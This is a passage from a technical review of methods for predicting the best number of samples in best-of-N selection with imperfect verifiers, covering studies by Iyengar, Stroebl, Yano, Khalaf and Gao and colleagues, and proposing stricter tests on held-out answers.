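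| HumanEval, original tests | Accept/reject | 1.69 | 2.13 | 4.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, score threshold | Accept/reject | 2.74 | 6.70 | 4.07 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, highest score | Top-score | 3.28 | 1.58 | 2.11 |
| MATH and CodeContests | Coverage only | 3.3 | 2.6 | – |

The model has its largest advantage over the power law in the first row, which is also its easiest test. Iyengar simulated the verifier there with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and an average false-positive rate of 0.1, so the verifier's errors followed the model's assumptions. Accuracy levels off at a ceiling, while the power law keeps predicting growth. Iyengar describes 1.9 and 7.6 in the text as the errors at 8,192 samples, but lists them in his table as averages over all larger counts.

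With real unit tests, the advantage is 0.65 points on CodeContests and 0.44 on HumanEval, and both differences are statistically significant. The table slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Iyengar used the version of the verifier model he considered best justified for each dataset. When his automatic procedure chose the version from the pilot, the error was 2.40 points on CodeContests, 1.73 on HumanEval and 3.45 for the SWE-Bench threshold. All three are still lower than the power law's errors.

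Only one row, top-score selection on SWE-Bench Verified, involves a selection rule that can produce a peak on a single problem. The model's average error there is twice that of the power law. The tests used pilots of six patches per issue to predict accuracy at up to 16 patches. At 16, the model's prediction was 2.4 points too high and the power law's was 2.3 points too high, so most of the gap in average error comes from smaller counts.

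Other ways of estimating the score distributions could make the model's error far larger. The worst version's prediction was 22.6 points too high at 16 samples. It jointly estimated the shares of right and wrong answers in every score band, and six patches per issue are too few for that estimate.

Although the power law had the smallest error, it cannot predict a peak, because a curve of this form either rises throughout or falls throughout. Its small error suggests that accuracy on SWE-Bench had no pronounced peak within 16 samples. Top-score selection was harder to forecast on this benchmark, but it beat the best fixed threshold by 1.8 points with one sample and by 4.4 with 16.

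### Good choices from poor forecasts

Iyengar also used his model to choose among configurations, such as which language models to sample from and how many times to call the judge. These choices can be good even when the forecasts are inaccurate. On MATH with the simulated verifier, the largest forecast error among the available configurations averaged 11.1 points, but the configuration he chose using the model was on average only 0.54 points worse than the best one.

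A forecast error shared by every configuration does not affect which one is chosen. Iyengar proves that the accuracy lost is at most the forecast error for the chosen configuration minus the forecast error for the best one. Most of the large errors came from the random split of problems, which made one half of the benchmark harder than the other for every configuration.

The same bound applies if the configurations are sample counts. A forecast that is 10 points too high at every N still predicts the correct peak. One that is correct at 10 samples but 5 points too high at 100 could lead an engineer to choose 100 and lose up to 5 points. Errors in the upper tail can shift the predicted peak in this way because their effect is small at low sample counts and grows with N. Iyengar's good results are therefore limited evidence that top-score peaks can be predicted accurately.

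The model's score thresholds for the SWE-Bench verifier were better when it used error rates that varied by issue than when it used pooled rates. They performed 0.33 points below the best available with the varying rates and 2.36 points below with the pooled rates. Always using a threshold of 0.5 was only slightly worse than using pooled rates, at 2.62 points below the best.

### Measured peaks with a penalty

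Stroebl and colleagues measured how the best number of attempts depends on the penalty for a wrong submission. They generated 200 answers to each HumanEval task and submitted the first one that passed the original tests. They averaged the reward over 1,000 shuffles of the answers, using penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

The paper reports that its results align with its theoretical model of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B at a penalty of 4, the model's optimum is one attempt, consistent with the measured optimum of at most five.

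That agreement is a weak test, however, because "at most five" covers very different outcomes. In the theoretical model at a penalty of 4, reward changes as follows:

| Attempts | Average reward per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 |
| 2 | −0.043 |
| 3 | −0.171 |
| 5 | −0.313 |

Making five attempts instead of one would turn a gain into a substantial loss. The theoretical model also takes its solve rates from the same benchmark, so it describes data the researchers already had and does not forecast results on new tasks.

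A single set of easy and hard solve rates also cannot account for the measured differences between models. The best number of attempts was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama-3.1-70B, especially at low penalties.

A stricter test needs no new samples, since Stroebl and colleagues released all their code samples. For each task, an engineer could use 100 answers to estimate the solve rate and the acceptance rates, then predict the reward on the other 100. With r accepted answers, of which c are right, the measured reward is

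((c − λ(r − c)) / r) · (1 − C(n − r, N) / C(n, N))

where λ is the penalty. This replaces the 1,000 shuffles with an exact average. For a test on new tasks, the engineer would also have to split the tasks and estimate the easy and hard groups from one half only.

### Predicted peaks on simulated scores

For top-score selection, Yano and colleagues compared predicted and measured peaks on synthetic data. They drew Gaussian scores for right and wrong answers, with solve rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. All four curve shapes appeared as predicted. They report that when accuracy rose and then fell, the crossover count agreed well with the measured peak.

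The agreement cannot hold in general, because the crossover formula does not account for the solve rate and far overshoots the peak when the mean gap is large. In the earlier Gaussian example with a gap of 1, the formula gives 7.4 samples, while the tail-share rule gives 6 at p = 0.5 and 8 at p = 0.05. A simulation with a small mean gap can therefore show a good match that would not hold for a better verifier, which has a larger gap.

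Khalaf and colleagues report a similar match for HedgeTune. They plot true reward against distance from the original model's output, and HedgeTune recovers the sample count at which true reward is highest. However, HedgeTune takes true rewards as an input. If the same answers supply both that input and the measured curve, a match confirms that the search for the peak works, but not that a small labelled set can predict the peak for new answers.

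This can go wrong in the earlier example with a peak at seven samples, where the decline comes entirely from the top 1% of scores. In 37% of cases, a set of 100 labelled answers contains none of these top-scoring answers. HedgeTune may still find a peak in such a set, but the peak's position would depend on the chance order of right and wrong answers in the band of scores below.

### Why most problems can qualify while the average rises

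Yano and colleagues also tested their theory on real data, using 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model from Brown and colleagues' release. Each pair had 10,000 answers, and they scored every answer with six reward models. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. For each sample count, they drew that many answers from the pool 1,000 times and averaged the accuracy.

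In 70.76% of instances, right answers had a higher mean score and wrong answers had a larger spread of scores. Under the Gaussian theory, accuracy on all of these instances should rise and then fall as the sample count grows. But average accuracy kept rising, from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192 with the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. It also rose with every doubling of the sample count for all four reward models in the paper's tables, including this one.

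This is partly because the average can hide declines, and perhaps also because many of the predicted peaks lie beyond 8,192 samples. But the condition itself can be misleading, because a distribution's spread depends partly on its lower tail, which has almost no effect on which answer scores highest.

In an invented example, right answers have Gaussian scores with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. Of the wrong answers, 80% are plausible, with a mean of 0, and 20% are obviously bad, with a mean of −4. Each group has a spread of 1. Together, the wrong answers have a mean of −0.8 and a spread of 1.89, so the problem meets the condition, and the formula puts the crossover at about eight samples. But accuracy never falls, because local precision rises with the score throughout the range. The bad answers affect only the lower end, and the plausible ones have the same spread as the right answers but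 a lower mean.

This is a practical concern because most of the reward models produced long lower tails for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 70.76% therefore measures how often means and spreads fit a pattern, not how often accuracy declines. An engineer could reduce the problem by comparing spreads only above the median, or by directly measuring local precision among the highest scores.

### Early stopping and the declining subset

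Yano and colleagues tested their label-free stopping rule on these curves. They reported separate results for a subset of problems whose curves decline, which they class as "reward hacking". The table gives their results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model. The last column is an illustration, explained below.

| Sample count | All problems | Declining subset | Declining subset with early stopping | Illustration |
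|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32.6% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| 256 | 35.1% | 16.3% | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| 1,024 | 36.1% | 15.1% | 15.6% | 14.4% |
| 2,048 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| 4,096 | 37.1% | 10.3% | 12.6% | 9.4% |
| 8,192 | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 2.9% |

Accuracy on the declining subset barely changes up to 1,024 samples and then collapses as the count approaches the pool size of 10,000. Gaussian tails would normally produce a more gradual decline. The collapse suggests the researchers chose these problems by outcome, for example because accuracy was low at the largest counts.

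The illustration shows what such a choice can do. Assume that the verifier's scores are unrelated to correctness and that every problem has a solve rate of 16%. True accuracy is then 16% at every sample count. Now keep only the problems whose highest-scoring answer out of 10,000 happens to be wrong. A random subset of N answers contains that answer with probability N/10,000 and then gives a wrong submission. Otherwise it is right about 16% of the time, so measured accuracy is

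0.16 · (1 − N/10,000)

Accuracy falls to 2.9% at 8,192 samples, even though fresh samples would show no decline. The formula assumes that each subset contains an answer at most once. If the draws allow repeats, accuracy falls only to 7.1%.

The close match does not prove that the real declines are an artifact. On some of the problems, wrong answers may really get most of the highest scores. Accuracy on the subset for the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model also changes differently, falling only from 25.2% to 17.9%. But a decline concentrated near the pool size is poor evidence for a peak unless it also appears in answers that were not used to choose the problems.

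The choice of subset also favors early stopping. In the illustration, any rule that draws fewer answers appears to improve accuracy, although it makes no real difference. Even with this advantage, the rule recovers only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost between 32 and 8,192 samples for the four reward models in the paper's table. A rule that stopped near the true peak should recover most of it.

The results for all problems avoid this bias. The next table gives accuracy with a budget of 8,192 samples. The last column estimates the accuracy of a fixed sample count with the same average compute, by interpolating between the measured accuracies at 4,096 and 8,192 samples.

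| Reward model | Samples saved | No stopping | Early stopping | Fixed count at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 27.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 37.2% |
| Skywork 4B | 21.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| Skywork 8B | 27.9% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Allen AI 8B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 34.2% |

The rule saves between a fifth and a third of the samples with almost no loss of accuracy. A smaller fixed count, chosen without any theory, would achieve most of that saving, because accuracy changes so little over the last doubling of the sample count. The rule is more accurate than the smaller fixed count by at most 0.2 points with the Skywork models and about 0.8 points with the Allen AI model.

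Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method by Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi. At an average of 1,024 samples, Yano and colleagues' rule reached 33.9%, compared with 31.5% to 32.2% for the versions that could use that many samples. At 32 and 64 samples, some of the earlier versions did slightly better. The comparison supports using the rule to save computation at large sample budgets, but it does not test whether the crossover count is close to the peak.

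### Fitting a curve that can bend

An engineer can also fit a formula with a peak directly to measured results, without modeling the verifier's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They selected answers with one reward model and scored them with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human preferences. They plotted the gold reward against how far selection had moved the output from the original model's.

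They measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For top-score selection without ties, it depends only on the sample count:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With d as the square root of this value, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

gain = d · (α − β·d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is highest at d = α/(2β). If that value is 2, the KL divergence at the peak is 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

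Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to a KL divergence of about 6, or roughly 1,000 samples. They then collected data at a divergence of about 10, or roughly 60,000 samples, and the formula still fit well. This is a stronger test than most because they chose the formula first. But the formula describes average reward, which can fall without limit. It cannot give an accuracy ceiling because accuracy cannot fall below zero.

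The peak count is also much less certain than the reward at the peak. Raising α/(2β) by 10%, from 2 to 2.2, moves the peak from 147 samples to about 343. If 2 is the true value, using 343 samples loses only 1% of the maximum gain.

Fitting the formula to small sample counts is riskier. If accuracy follows the formula exactly, with a maximum gain of 20 percentage points at 400 samples, the gain is 11.7 points at 4 samples and 16.9 at 16. Fitting the formula to those two values recovers the peak. The next table shows the effect of a one-point error in the measurement at 16 samples.

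| Measured gain at 16 samples | Predicted peak | Accuracy lost by using it |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9 points | 63 samples | 0.8 points |
| 16.9 points | 400 samples | None |
| 17.9 points | about 53,000 samples | 3.3 points |

Measuring accuracy at more sample counts helps, but mainly if some of them are large enough to show the curve flattening. By then the engineer has already generated many of the samples that the prediction was meant to save. For top-score selection, a formula of this kind is still a more suitable baseline than the power law in Iyengar's tests, because it can represent both the rise and the fall in accuracy.

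### Comparing predicted and measured peaks directly

None of these experiments compares a peak sample count predicted from a small pilot with one measured on fresh answers scored by a real reward model. Chen and colleagues come closest for voting, and Yano and colleagues for top-score selection, but both comparisons use simulated data.

The data for a direct test already exist. With 10,000 labelled and scored answers per problem, an engineer could use 32 as a pilot to predict the peak and split the rest into two halves. The first half would give a measured peak, and the second would give the accuracy at both the predicted and measured sample counts. The halves need to be separate because the location of the highest point on a nearly flat curve is partly due to chance. With about 5,000 answers in each half, the curves would be reasonably precise up to 500 samples when averaged over many problems.

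A test of the predictions should report how much accuracy is lost by using the predicted count instead of the measured peak, because on a flat curve an error of several hundred samples may barely reduce accuracy. It should also compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as always using the full budget. That baseline would be hard to beat with a single count for all problems on Yano and colleagues' data, because the average curves for all four tabulated reward models were still rising at 8,192 samples. The correct prediction for those curves is that they don't peak within that range.

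Iyengar found no comparable public data for software agents. The collections he found have at most about 25 labelled attempts by one agent at each SWE-Bench issue, so his test stops at 16. He has written software to collect and analyze more attempts per issue, but has not used it to do so. Collecting 64 attempts per issue would require about 32,000 agent runs.
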